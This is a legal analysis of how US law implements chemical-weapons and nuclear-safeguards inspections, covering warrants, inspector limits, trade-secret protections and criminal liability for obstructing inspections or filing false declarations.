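John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, raised a different objection, based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, in Senate testimony that appears in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). The clause sets out how the government must appoint its officers, and the Supreme Court applies it to anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law. Yoo argued that OPCW staff would exercise such authority by choosing and searching American sites, although no American official had appointed them or could remove them. He proposed that American officials carry out the searches with the foreign inspectors as advisers, or that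 the President or the Secretary of Commerce appoint the inspectors as officers. For the choice of sites, he proposed requiring a warrant from a federal judge who had real discretion to refuse it.

The 1998 act only partly resolves Yoo's objection. The State Department must authorize every inspection, and a judge must approve any that the company resists. But OPCW staff carry out the inspections, and judges have little discretion over routine ones. Whether the inspectors exercise "significant authority" is debatable, because they report their findings to the OPCW and cannot arrest or penalize anyone.

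Roger Pilon, of the libertarian Cato Institute, doubted that any drafting could solve the problem, because he thought the treaty would achieve less the closer it came to satisfying the Constitution. In his testimony he agreed with Yoo that the inspections would fail much of the *Burger* test, but argued that adding warrants would make verification less effective, especially if other countries copied them. Yoo also acknowledged that the possibility of a refused warrant could weaken trust among the members.

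### The Senate's condition on warrants

The constitutional argument mattered in the Senate. In his opening statement at the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention* hearing on April 8, 1997, Foreign Relations Committee chairman Jesse Helms called the treaty "not constitutional". He also called it unverifiable and predicted that it would not work.

The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, in Resolution 75, by 74 votes to 26. One of the resolution's conditions was a compromise that Helms and the majority leader, Trent Lott, had won from the Clinton administration. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, it required a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the target did not agree to it. Heritage opposed the treaty and considered it a threat to constitutional rights even with this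 condition.

The condition was stricter than the Justice Department had thought necessary. In 1996 Shiffrin defended a bill that allowed administrative warrants for challenge inspections of declared sites, on the theory that these plants belonged to a regulated industry and expected inspectors. He thought only undeclared sites might require a criminal warrant. The administration also wanted an exception for emergencies, but section 305 contains none for treaty inspections.

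Congress wrote the Senate's condition into the 1998 act and settled most of the other disputed points in the opponents' favor. It required warrants for routine inspections without consent, and it did not ban injunctions. Section 503 expressly lets a person facing a search challenge the act's constitutionality in court, and until the end of 2000 the courts had to give such cases priority. The act also included the right to sue for damages that Kellman and Tanzman wanted, but in addition to warrants rather than in place of them.

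Section 102 also bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the act or the Convention, as a condition of a contract or other federal benefit. Section 308 puts a similar rule into procurement law. An agency may still require a contractor to accept inspections that check whether it is doing the work it was paid for.

### What the inspectors may not demand

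Consent or a warrant does not open everything to the inspectors. Under section 304, an inspection can extend to anything on the premises that relates to compliance with the Convention, including records, processes and vehicles. But unless the Convention requires it, the inspection may not cover:

- financial, pricing or personnel data
- sales and marketing data, apart from shipments
- research or patent data
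- data the company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules
- people entering or leaving the site, vehicles entering it, or personal passenger cars leaving it.

The words "unless required by the Convention" weaken these protections, so a company cannot hide evidence of an undeclared chemical by labeling it as research. If the inspectors and the company disagree, a warrant or a facility agreement may settle the dispute. Facility agreements, which the US government makes with the OPCW for particular sites, specify which areas, equipment, computers and records are open to inspection and which are not. Every Schedule 1 facility must have one, and so must a Schedule 2 plant unless the owner and the OPCW agree that it is unnecessary. The owner of a Schedule 3 plant can request one.

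The act also limits who may attend an inspection. An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, though the U.S. Code now makes an exception for plants that destroy chemical weapons. Staff from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration are barred from attending. This reassures companies that a treaty inspection will not become a pollution audit, although agencies may share information from an inspection to enforce other laws.

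Under section 402, a company may refuse a routine inspection to verify a mixture if the chemical concentration is low enough to excuse the company from reporting that mixture. Section 403 similarly exempts unlisted organic chemicals that form by accident and leave the plant as waste. Neither section limits challenge inspections.

### Do the American exceptions weaken the treaty?

Under section 307, the President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. Only the President has this power, so a company worried about its military work can ask the President to deny the inspection but has no right to a denial. Inspectors can take samples, and the site's owner or manager decides who collects them, but section 304 bans sending samples to laboratories abroad, so any analysis must happen in the United States.

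Amy Smithson and Jonathan Tucker, two American specialists on chemical weapons, argued that exceptions of this kind undermined the treaty and set a bad example for other members. The national security exception is the easiest to criticize because the Convention lets a government protect secrets through managed access but does not let a president cancel an inspection. The Convention also allows no reservations to its articles. If a president used section 307 to block a valid challenge inspection, the refusal would be legal under American law but would probably put the United States in breach of the Convention.

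The ban on exporting samples makes the results of an inspection in the United States harder to trust. Inspectors can do some analysis on site, but the Convention provides for outside laboratories when that is not enough. If another country accused the United States of a violation, the accuser would have to accept results from a laboratory on American soil. Any country with something to hide could adopt the same rule and cite the American one as a precedent.

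The concentration limits affect more ordinary cases. Section 402 exempts mixtures that contain less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. If a plant makes 1,000 metric tons a year of a 79 percent mixture, the mixture is exempt even though it contains 790 tons of the chemical, nearly four times the amount that would normally open a plant to inspection.

Defenders of the exceptions can answer that a sample may reveal more than a banned chemical. A competitor could learn about a catalyst or an impurity that took years of research to control, and the company could do little to recover the secret once the sample had left the country. Reporting every dilute mixture would burden many businesses whose products would make poor starting materials for weapons. The President may use section 307 only in a way "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", and some military sites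 may be too sensitive even for managed access. The treaty also needed 67 votes in a Senate where opponents had made sovereignty a central issue, so the United States might not have joined without the exceptions.

The political argument explains the exceptions better than it justifies them. The Fourth Amendment required Congress to provide for warrants in some form, but the Constitution did not require a presidential veto or a ban on sending samples abroad. The veto does the most damage because the treaty has no equivalent and the President could use it to block the inspection another country most wanted. The sample ban is easier to defend as long as other members trust American laboratories.

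### Trade secrets and compensation

Fear of industrial espionage does not entitle a company to refuse a warrant. Congress instead restricted what officials may do with information from inspections and gave companies a way to recover losses.

Section 404 of the act protects confidential business information from Freedom of Information Act requests, but the government can still pass it to the OPCW and other member countries as the Convention requires, to congressional committees that ask for it in writing, and to agencies enforcing the law. The government must also disclose the information when it decides that disclosure is in the national interest. The company then normally gets 30 days' notice and can object at a hearing, unless notice would harm national security or law enforcement. The criminal penalty for leaks covers employees of the OPCW's Technical Secretariat as well as American officials.

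If a secret gets out anyway, the company can sue the United States under section 103. Claims that the government has taken property go to the Court of Federal Claims, though district courts can also hear those worth $10,000 or less. A company planning to sue in the Court of Federal Claims must tell the State Department at least a year in advance. The department spends that year seeking redress through diplomacy and other means, and the year does not count toward the deadline for suing.

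Rotunda had worried about how a company could prove its case if a foreign inspector ignored an American subpoena, and wanted the US government to bear that risk. Section 103 partly shifts the risk to the government. The company must first present enough evidence to support a finding that an inspector or OPCW official disclosed or took its information without permission. The government must then disprove the claim. In deciding whether the company has presented enough evidence, the court considers factors including how valuable and how widely available the information was, and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

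Rotunda also argued that the inspectors' entry was itself a taking of property, for which the government would owe compensation even if no secrets leaked. That claim looks weaker after *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court gave owners strong protection against laws that let outsiders onto their land but treated reasonable government searches and many health and safety inspections differently. A company will probably not be compensated for the inconvenience of a lawful inspection alone.

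After paying a claim, the United States tries to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. Under the U.S. Code, the inspector responsible for a leak and any foreign companies that knowingly helped face at least ten years of sanctions, including a ban on loans from American banks. A foreign government that encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, such as the loss of military aid, though the President can waive these for national security reasons. American companies can also sue the foreign person or business that received their secrets, without waiting for the government to act.

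## Is filing a false declaration a crime?

Filing a false declaration is a crime if the person who files it knows that it is false. Prosecutors would more likely use section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a general law against lying to the federal government, which allows up to five years in prison. The 1998 act probably does not apply, because its section 405 covers failing or refusing to submit a report and does not mention false reports.

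### What must a company declare?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 712* sets the duties for Schedule 1 chemicals, *Part 713* for Schedule 2, *Part 714* for Schedule 3 and *Part 715* for organic chemicals not on any schedule. The threshold for declaring a chemical is often well below the threshold for routine inspection of a site.

| Type of chemical | Amount that triggers an annual declaration | What the company declares |
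|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | More than 100 grams produced at the facility in a year | Quantity to the nearest gram |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 metric ton produced, processed or consumed at one plant in any of the past three years | Quantity to the nearest 10 grams, 1 kilogram or 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 3 | More than 30 metric tons produced at one plant in a year | A range, such as 30 to 200 tons |
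| Other organic chemicals | More than 200 metric tons produced at the site in a year, or more than 30 tons of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | A range |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, production, processing and consumption count separately toward the declaration threshold. A plant that makes 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol and consumes 300 kilograms has nothing to declare, because neither amount exceeds that chemical's one-ton threshold. But a plant that exceeded the threshold two years ago must still file, even if its latest annual figure is zero.

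The Schedule 3 total for a site includes only the output of plants that each made more than 30 tons of the chemical, so a company can correctly declare less than its site produced.

Companies must file declarations for the previous year by February 28. The eCFR's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 712* gives this date for Schedule 1 facilities, and it also applies to the other types. Companies must forecast the next year's activities involving listed chemicals by September 3. If a company later plans to raise its Schedule 3 production above the forecast range, it must file another declaration at least 15 days before the increase begins. A new Schedule 1 facility must file 200 days before it starts making more than 100 grams a year.

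### Correcting errors and keeping records

A company generally has 15 days to amend a declaration after a change in its production information, and 30 days after a change in its ownership or contact details. If an inspection shows that a declaration needs amending, the company has 45 days to amend it after receiving a letter from BIS. It can correct minor typographical errors in a later declaration.

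Some mistakes are more serious than typing errors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 bulletin on the Convention described companies that had to amend their declarations because they had used sales figures instead of production. The mistake was most common when staff away from the plant filled in the forms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 721* requires companies to keep the documents behind each declaration for five years from the date it was due or filed, whichever is later. Federal prosecutors also usually have five years to bring criminal charges. Sites subject to routine inspection must keep their records on the premises or be able to retrieve them there electronically. If a company keeps digital copies in place of originals, its system must preserve the first version and log who made each change and when. Once BIS or another authorized agency asks for a record,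 even informally, the company needs written permission to destroy it.

### The gap in section 405

Section 405's wording is about failing or refusing "to submit any report" to the government "in accordance with" the act or its regulations, not about false reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement rule counts a declaration as a report, but a company that files one on time with a false figure has still submitted it.

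The government could argue that a company that files a false report has not submitted it "in accordance with" the regulations. Part 714 requires a company to declare the range that contains its actual production. If the company knowingly declares a different range, it has not submitted the declaration that the rule requires. This reading fits the purpose of the act, because the OPCW uses declarations to decide which plants it can inspect and what to check there. The willfulness requirement would protect companies that made honest mistakes.

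The argument has two weaknesses. First, "in accordance with" could refer only to the form and timing of a report. Congress can punish false reports explicitly, as it did in the Clean Water Act, which separately makes it a crime to knowingly make a false material statement in a required report. Second, courts tend to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The government might do better in a civil case, where it needs less proof, but section 405 would still have the same meaning.

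A better argument under section 405 relies on the duty to amend. If a company knows it declared the wrong range and does nothing, it has arguably failed to submit the amended declaration that the regulations require. The company could reply that the regulations call for an amendment when there is a "change" in the information, and a figure that was false from the beginning has not changed. But the rules expressly excuse companies from promptly correcting minor typographical errors, which implies they must promptly correct substantive ones.

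Some false filings also omit a clearly required document. Part 714 requires a separate form for each Schedule 3 chemical above the threshold. A company that declares one such chemical and deliberately omits another has failed to submit the second form, even if the first is accurate.

### How section 1001 applies

Section 1001 does not depend on the wording of the 1998 act. To convict someone of making a false statement, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that:

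- the person made a false statement, or used a document that contained one
- the falsehood was material
- the person acted knowingly and willfully
- the matter was within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch of the federal government.

A statement is material if it could influence the decision of the body that receives it, a definition the Supreme Court used in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995). The statement does not have to change the decision. A false Schedule 3 range that keeps a site below the 200-ton inspection threshold would easily qualify, but an error of one gram in a Schedule 1 declaration might not.

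The Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that the *Bryan* test for willfulness applies, so it must prove the person knew that making the false statement was unlawful.

Jurisdiction is easy to establish when the statement is a declaration filed with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped and the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. The Supreme Court held that both lies fell within section 1001 because the agencies had the authority to investigate such reports. BIS has a clear legal basis for collecting chemical declarations. It can also ask a company for information to check its compliance, and in 2006 it agreed to allow 30 days for a reply. A knowingly false reply could be a separate crime.

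The maximum sentence under Section 1001 is five years in prison, or eight if the offense involves terrorism. Because the crime is a felony, the fine can normally reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization. Section 1001 provides no civil penalty.

The person who signs a false declaration may not be the one who lied. A responsible official certifies on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Schedule 3 Declaration or Report Certification Form* (2004) that the information is "true and complete" to the best of their knowledge and belief. Companies that file online make a similar promise with each submission, under the Bureau's *Web-DESI Certification Letter*. An official who honestly relies on false figures from a plant has not committed the offense. The plant manager who supplied them could still be guilty, because federal law also punishes someone who willfully causes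 another person to commit a prohibited act.

The certification on the 2004 form does not cite section 1001 or mention any penalty. By contrast, the signer of a statement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules acknowledges that a false statement may lead to imprisonment or a fine. Section 1001 applies even without such a warning, but adding one to chemical declarations would make it easier to prove that the signer knew lying was illegal.

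Section 1001 is the stronger basis for prosecuting a lie because it covers false statements directly and courts have interpreted it for decades. The argument from "in accordance with" would be most useful if the government wanted a civil penalty instead of a criminal conviction.

### Lying to an inspector on site

Suppose a plant manager lies in answer to an OPCW inspector's question while the American escorts listen. A defense lawyer could argue that section 1001 does not cover the lie because the OPCW is not part of the US government.

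But section 1001 applies to false statements on matters within federal jurisdiction, even those not made directly to a federal official. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), an employee of a defense contractor lied on a security questionnaire, which the employer passed to the Defense Department. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove the employee knew the matter was within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

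Lower courts have looked at how closely a statement relates to a federal agency's work. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld section 1001 charges over false drinking-water data sent to state officials, because the federal Environmental Protection Agency still had authority over water safety. In *United States v. Facchini* (1989), another appeals court held that section 1001 did not cover lies to Oregon's unemployment agency, because they had no direct relationship with an authorized federal function.

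A chemical inspection looks closer to *Wright*, because American officials authorize it and rule on the inspectors' requests for access. Afterward, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews the OPCW's report and can require the company to amend its declaration. A false answer about production could affect those decisions.

The defense could still argue that the manager was trying to influence the OPCW, whose inspectors had to decide whether the declaration was accurate. That argument would be stronger if the lie concerned something BIS had no reason to act on. Prosecutors would probably succeed if the lie concerned the company's declaration or the access it had to provide, but this is uncertain without a case involving treaty inspectors.

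The escorts can remove much of the doubt by asking the question themselves. In other parts of an inspection, the company already deals directly with American officials. For instance, before a challenge inspection, its representatives must brief both the inspectors and the American host team on the site's activities, so a lie in that briefing is also a lie to the US government.

A manager who stays silent has not made a false statement. The Fifth Amendment also protects individuals, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. However, the amendment does not give anyone a right to lie. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), a union official falsely answered "no" when federal investigators asked whether he had taken money from an employer. The Supreme Court held that even a simple denial could violate section 1001.

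Lying to inspectors on site may also violate section 306 of the 1998 act. If a manager lies to send the inspectors to the wrong building, the lie delays or impedes the inspection, and the government does not need to show that section 1001 covers the OPCW.

### Lying can be punished more severely than refusing entry

| Conduct | Law most likely to apply | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Willfully refusing inspectors who have a warrant | Section 306 | One year |
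| Willfully filing no declaration | Section 405 | One year |
| Filing a declaration known to be false | Section 1001 | Five years |
| Lying to an inspector about a declaration | Probably section 1001 | Five years |
| Making an honest mistake | None | None |

There is good reason to treat a false declaration more seriously than a refusal to admit inspectors, because a false declaration may go unnoticed for years and the United States may unknowingly pass the false data to the OPCW. When a company refuses entry, the government knows about the problem and can ask a court to order access.

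The maximum sentences may exaggerate the difference, though. Under the advisory federal sentencing guidelines, a first-time offender whose false statement caused no financial loss would usually start with a range of zero to six months in prison. A felony record could matter more to a manager than the longer maximum sentence.

The gap between the penalties also gives a company with something to hide a reason to file nothing, since failing to file carries a maximum of one year in prison. But section 1001 also punishes concealing a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device". If the company had a duty to declare its production and took active steps to hide it, prosecutors could seek the longer sentence without proving that it made a false statement.

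### Example: a plant that understates its production

Suppose a plant made 260 metric tons of phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical, in 2025. It sold 190 tons and used the other 70 to make another product. In February 2026, the company declared production of 30 to 200 tons. The correct range was 200 to 1,000 tons, because companies must also count any Schedule 3 chemical they make and then convert into something else, unless it exists only briefly and cannot be isolated. The false range kept the site off the list for routine inspection.

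If someone at headquarters used the sales figures by mistake, the company has committed neither offense. If an engineer then discovers the error on June 1, the company has until June 16 to submit an amended declaration. Managers who know about that duty and deliberately ignore it risk a charge under section 405.

If the plant manager knew the real figure and chose the lower range to avoid an inspection, section 1001 fits well. The declaration was false, the falsehood affected whether inspectors could visit, and BIS had authority over the matter. The manager could face up to five years in prison, and the company a fine of up to $500,000.

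The government could also try section 405, which has a maximum civil penalty of $9,624 for each violation. It could argue that the false declaration was not submitted "in accordance with" the rules, and that the company later failed to amend it. A third claim might be simpler. If the company had forecast production of 30 to 200 tons for 2025 and then planned to exceed 200, it had to file another declaration before the increase. Willfully failing to do so would violate section 405 regardless of what "in accordance with" means. If all three claims succeeded, the maximum total penalty would be $28,872.

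Now suppose inspectors visit the site because of another chemical, and the manager tells them, in front of a BIS escort, that the plant made only 190 tons. That would probably be a second violation of section 1001. If the manager had also altered the production log to deceive the government, prosecutors could use 18 U.S.C. 1519, which carries up to 20 years in prison for falsifying records to obstruct a federal matter.

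Before bringing any of these charges, investigators would need to check where on the site the company made the chemical. If one plant made 190 tons and three smaller plants made the other 70, at most 30 each, the company was right to declare 30 to 200 tons.

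## How does the 2006 law on nuclear inspections differ?

The 2006 act follows the 1998 act closely, banning obstruction in similar words and letting owners insist on a warrant in most cases. But it punishes obstruction with up to five years in prison, compared with one year under the 1998 act. The agreement it implements is also looser, because the United States joined voluntarily and may exclude anything of direct national security significance.

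### Why the United States accepted nuclear inspections

In the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would raise their industries' costs and expose trade secrets while American companies avoided both. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised that the United States would accept the same safeguards it asked of others, except for its weapons programs. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), called this promise critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. The resulting safeguards agreement took effect in December 1980.

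The Additional Protocol has a similar history. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons, partly at sites near facilities the IAEA was already inspecting. The IAEA's board approved a stronger model agreement in 1997, and many countries without nuclear weapons urged the United States to accept it too. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, told the committee in 2004 that fewer countries would have accepted protocols of their own if the United States had not accepted one.

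IAEA inspectors have little to discover in a country that openly has nuclear weapons. Susan Burk, then a senior State Department official, said the inspections served a "political purpose" by showing American support for the system, according to the Arms Control Association. A company that locked inspectors out would therefore probably not be hiding a secret weapons program, but it would embarrass the government. In 2003, for instance, American officials were pressing Iran to accept a protocol while the United States had not yet ratified its own.

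Part of that delay came from the Pentagon. Christine Kucia reported in *Bush Sends IAEA Legislation to Hill; Pentagon Objections Overcome* that defense officials were worried about inspections at facilities with weapons-related materials. Their concerns held up the draft implementing legislation, which reached Congress more than 18 months after the Protocol itself.

### The national security exclusion

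Article 1.b of the American protocol lets the United States exclude activities "with direct national security significance", along with any related locations and information. No country without nuclear weapons has this right. The government can leave a site out of its declaration, refuse a visit or forbid a particular inspection method. For example, according to the Senate committee's report, the United States said it would not allow environmental sampling at current and former weapons production sites.

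Brooks testified that the government can invoke the exclusion without explanation and that the IAEA has no right to challenge it. But he said it was not a "national inconvenience exemption", so the burden of filling out forms would not be a reason to use it.

Article 1.c lets the government use managed access at sensitive places instead. The government can take the same measures as in chemical inspections, and it may also remove papers or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Article 7 allows every country with a protocol to manage access for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

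The exclusion resembles the President's veto over chemical inspections in section 307 of the 1998 act, but it has a much firmer basis in international law because the IAEA agreed to it in the Protocol. It also differs in that the department whose secrets are at stake makes the decision, rather than the President alone.

A company cannot invoke the exclusion itself. In *Commerce Department Role in Implementing the U.S. Additional Protocol* (2004), Peter Lichtenbaum, then an assistant secretary of commerce, told senators that BIS was building a system to collect companies' reports and let other agencies mark the activities they wanted to exclude. If a company made commercial equipment beside a secret defense program, the government could keep that location out of the national declaration. A company with a reporting duty would still have to report to the US government, even if the IAEA never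 saw the information.

The U.S. Senate attached binding conditions to its consent in March 2004. To meet one of them, President Bush certified in a White House notice that rules on using the exclusion would be in force within 180 days of ratification. The agencies had many rules to write. Peter Crail's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol* reports that Bush did not sign the ratification until December 30, 2008, more than four years after the Senate consented.

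### What the 2006 act prohibits

The main offense, in section 8124 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, is willfully refusing, disrupting, delaying or otherwise impeding complementary access. The ban also covers "an entry in connection with such access", so a guard who deliberately holds inspectors at the gate could violate it.

Section 8141 makes it an offense to willfully fail or refuse to keep a required record, submit required information to the US government, or let officials see or copy a record as the regulations require. The access duty covers ordinary records as well as confidential ones, so the 2006 act avoids the gap in section 405 of the 1998 act.

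Neither act makes false reporting a separate offense, so prosecutors would again rely mainly on section 1001. But the 2006 act gives them a better argument that a false report also violates the act itself. Its warrant rules refer to evidence that reported information is "incorrect or incomplete", and then call this "that violation". Congress apparently assumed that a company breaks the rules by filing wrong information, not only by filing nothing.

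The argument is not conclusive. "Violation" could mean a breach of the reporting regulations, while section 8141 still punishes only a failure or refusal to submit information. A court could also hesitate to infer a crime from the wording of a section about warrants.

| | 1998 act | 2006 act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | Obstructing an authorized inspection; failing to keep records, file reports or open exempt records | Obstructing complementary access or entry for it; failing to keep records, file reports or open records as the regulations require |
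| Mental state | Willful, and also knowing for a criminal conviction | Willful |
| Civil maximum in 2026 | $48,119 a day for obstruction; $9,624 for each records violation | $39,106 a day for obstruction; $39,106 for each records violation |
| Maximum prison term | One year | Five years |
| Who imposes the civil penalty | The State Department, at the request of BIS | The agency that regulates the site |
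| Type of warrant | Administrative for a routine inspection, criminal for a challenge inspection | Administrative |
| False reports | No separate offense; section 1001 applies | No separate offense; section 1001 applies |

The difference in the required mental state may matter in civil cases. In the 1998 act, the word "knowingly" supports the argument that a reckless violation is enough for a fine. The 2006 act lacks that word and uses only "willfully" for both civil and criminal penalties. Courts usually give a word the same meaning in civil and criminal cases under one statute, so a company could argue that even a civil penalty requires proof that it knew its conduct was unlawful.

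### Smaller daily fines, longer sentences

Congress set the maximum civil penalty for obstruction at $25,000 in both acts. The current figures, listed together in the eCFR, differ because the 1998 amount has been adjusted for eight more years of inflation. Commerce's own penalty rule for nuclear sites, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings*, still listed the original $25,000 in February 2026.

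As in the 1998 act, each day of continuing obstruction counts as a separate violation. If a company kept IAEA inspectors out for 30 days after a judge issued a warrant, the maximum civil penalty would be 30 × $39,106 = $1,173,180, which is $270,390 less than under the 1998 act. This total again applies only if the warrant, or a series of warrants, lasted the full 30 days.

For records violations, the 2006 law instead has the higher maximum civil penalty, because only the 1998 act set a lower maximum for these violations. A company that willfully fails to file a nuclear report faces a maximum civil penalty about four times as high as one that fails to file a chemical declaration.

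The five-year maximum sentence makes obstruction a felony instead of a misdemeanor, normally with the same maximum fines as a false statement under section 1001. The 1998 act gives a company an incentive to file nothing instead of lying. The 2006 act removes that incentive because failing to file and lying both carry a maximum of five years.

### Why five years?

The bill that the Bush administration sent to Congress in November 2003 already included the five-year sentence. The administration's analysis, which the Congressional Record printed that December, lists the sentence but gives no reason for it. It describes the penalties as applying to failures to keep records and file reports, and does not mention prison for refusing an inspector.

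By April 2006, a Senate committee bill, the *U.S. Additional Protocol Implementation Act* (2006), made obstruction punishable by up to five years in prison, the same maximum as for the other kind of violation, again without an explanation in its text. The Senate later added its implementing legislation to a bill on nuclear cooperation with India. The final version of that bill kept the legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*.

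One possible reason is that the drafters wanted to treat a missing report as seriously as a false one. Five years is the usual maximum for false statements under section 1001, and the 2003 analysis says the United States depends on companies' reports to meet its obligations under the Protocol. But this explains the penalty for missing reports better than the penalty for obstruction. It also doesn't explain why Congress left the chemical penalty at one year, since the United States depends on company declarations there too.

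### How the government imposes a penalty

The head of the responsible agency must first notify the company of the alleged violation and the proposed penalty. The company has 15 days from receiving the notice to request a hearing. If it does not, the order becomes final.

At the hearing, an administrative judge decides whether a violation is more likely than not and sets the penalty. The judge must consider much the same factors as under the 1998 act. The decision is only a recommendation to the head of the agency, who has 60 days to change or cancel it. The company has 30 days after the final order to petition a federal appeals court in the District of Columbia or where the violation occurred.

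The nuclear procedure is simpler than the chemical one, in which the State Department must decide a case that Commerce has investigated. But it gives a company less protection, because one department can investigate the violation, bring the case and make the final decision on it before it reaches a court.

Section 8143 works like section 502 of the 1998 act. It lets the agency ask a federal district court to order a company to stop obstructing a visit, or to take any action that the 2006 act or the Protocol requires.

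### When does the government need a warrant?

As under the 1998 act, the owner or person in charge of a location can withhold consent without giving a reason, and the government may then seek an administrative warrant.

Section 8123 of the U.S. Code requires the judge to issue the warrant promptly if the government's affidavit states that the Protocol is in force, applies to the location and allows the visit. The affidavit must also list what the inspectors want to search, limit them to the activities the Protocol permits, and say when the visit will start and how long it should last. Finally, it must give one of two reasons for choosing the location:

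- specific evidence gives probable cause to believe that required information about a location is incorrect or incomplete, and that the inspectors will find evidence of this at the place they want to visit
- the choice followed a reasonable general plan based on specific neutral criteria.

The first reason resembles the test for a criminal search warrant, which the 1998 act requires for a contested challenge inspection, but the 2006 act requires only an administrative warrant. The second reason follows the Supreme Court's approach to workplace safety inspections. The administration's 2003 analysis assumed that the IAEA would write the neutral plan, but the 2006 act does not say who must write it.

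A neutral plan would fit uranium mines best, because the IAEA may visit them selectively to check for undeclared activity. Lichtenbaum testified that inspectors may visit other private sites under Commerce's rules only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and only after the United States has had a chance to clear it up. The Protocol also forbids the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so these sites do not face routine visits as chemical plants do.

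This could make some warrants hard to get. Suppose a company reports importing 30 pieces of nuclear equipment, but the supplier's government reports that 40 were shipped. Because the records conflict, a judge could reasonably find probable cause to believe the company's report is wrong. But if the IAEA notices an unexplained new building in a satellite photograph, it may have only a question. The Protocol allows a visit to resolve a question, while the act requires evidence of an error. A neutral plan would not justify the warrant either, because the IAEA chose the site for a specific reason.

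A failed warrant application would not necessarily breach the Protocol. If the United States cannot provide access to a private site, it may in most cases make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means, unless the site is a mine or nuclear facility. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Obtaining consent or warrants to conduct complementary access* therefore lets BIS seek consent for access to a neighboring property if the original location is unavailable. Refusals are less damaging than under the Chemical Weapons Convention as a result, but inspectors may have to settle for weaker evidence.

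Short notice is another constraint. The IAEA normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice, compared with 120 hours before an inspection of a Schedule 3 chemical plant. BIS would often learn of the problem earlier, because the United States expects a chance to answer the IAEA's question before the IAEA requests access.

The notice can fall to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, if inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another part of it. The government may then enter without consent or a warrant, if the Fourth Amendment allows it. The 1998 act has no such exception. An operator who insists on a warrant in this situation could be committing an offense immediately, depending on whether a court considered the site part of a closely regulated industry.

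The administration had wanted more freedom to enter without a warrant. According to its 2003 analysis, its draft imposed no warrant requirement beyond the Fourth Amendment's. The final act allows entry without a warrant or consent only for these short-notice visits.

### Which agency regulates a private site?

Bush divided the work among the agencies in Executive Order 13458, which the U.S. Code prints with the act. The order lets Commerce seek warrants for the locations it regulates, with help from the Attorney General if necessary, but does not name an agency to seek them for other sites. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

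For private sites, the main division is between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and BIS. Lichtenbaum described it in 2004, before either agency had finished its rules:

| Agency | Rules | Private activities |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | 10 CFR part 75 | Activities it licenses, such as uranium mills, infrastructure supporting nuclear facilities, and equipment exports |
| BIS | 15 CFR parts 781 to 786 | Activities without an NRC license, such as uranium mining, research without nuclear material, and making or importing specialized nuclear equipment |

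Lichtenbaum expected that no more than 500 commercial locations or activities outside the NRC's jurisdiction would have to be declared. That figure excluded one-time reports on abandoned uranium mines, which could number more than 1,000. A company whose activities had not changed since the previous year would only have to file a "no-change" form.

The government can apply more pressure at sites regulated by the NRC, which can suspend or revoke a company's license under its ordinary powers. That could cost a nuclear operator far more than $39,106 a day. BIS has no comparable license to take away from a university laboratory or a company that makes centrifuge parts for the domestic market, so the penalties in the 2006 act matter more at the sites BIS regulates.

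BIS published its nuclear rules on October 31, 2008. A company's consent covers much the same things as it does for a chemical inspection, but it also excludes anything of direct national security significance. As in a chemical inspection, the leader of the American escort team rules on the inspectors' requests, so a manager who doubts that a request is proper can ask for a decision before refusing it.

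### Limits on inspectors and data

The 2006 act bars nationals of countries the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism from entering the United States to carry out IAEA inspections. The 1998 act instead lists factors, such as past involvement in terrorism, for the President to consider when deciding whether to object to an individual chemical inspector. The nuclear rule is easier to apply, but it excludes inspectors because of their nationality alone.

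Another proposal for section 262, an amendment in the Congressional Record (2006), aimed to prevent the use of inspectors' equipment for espionage. Section 262 as it now appears in the U.S. Code does not mention equipment. It requires US government staff to accompany the inspectors at all times, and the President to assess, at least every five years, the security risks at sites open to inspection. Lichtenbaum had already told the Senate that BIS would arrange for a security expert to be available to check the IAEA's equipment.

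The 2006 act keeps the 1998 act's limits on pricing, personnel, research and similar data almost unchanged, but makes clear that the limit on financial data does not cover production data. Like the 1998 act, it bars environmental and workplace safety officials from visits to private sites. It also bars staff from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, since uranium mines are among the places the IAEA can visit.

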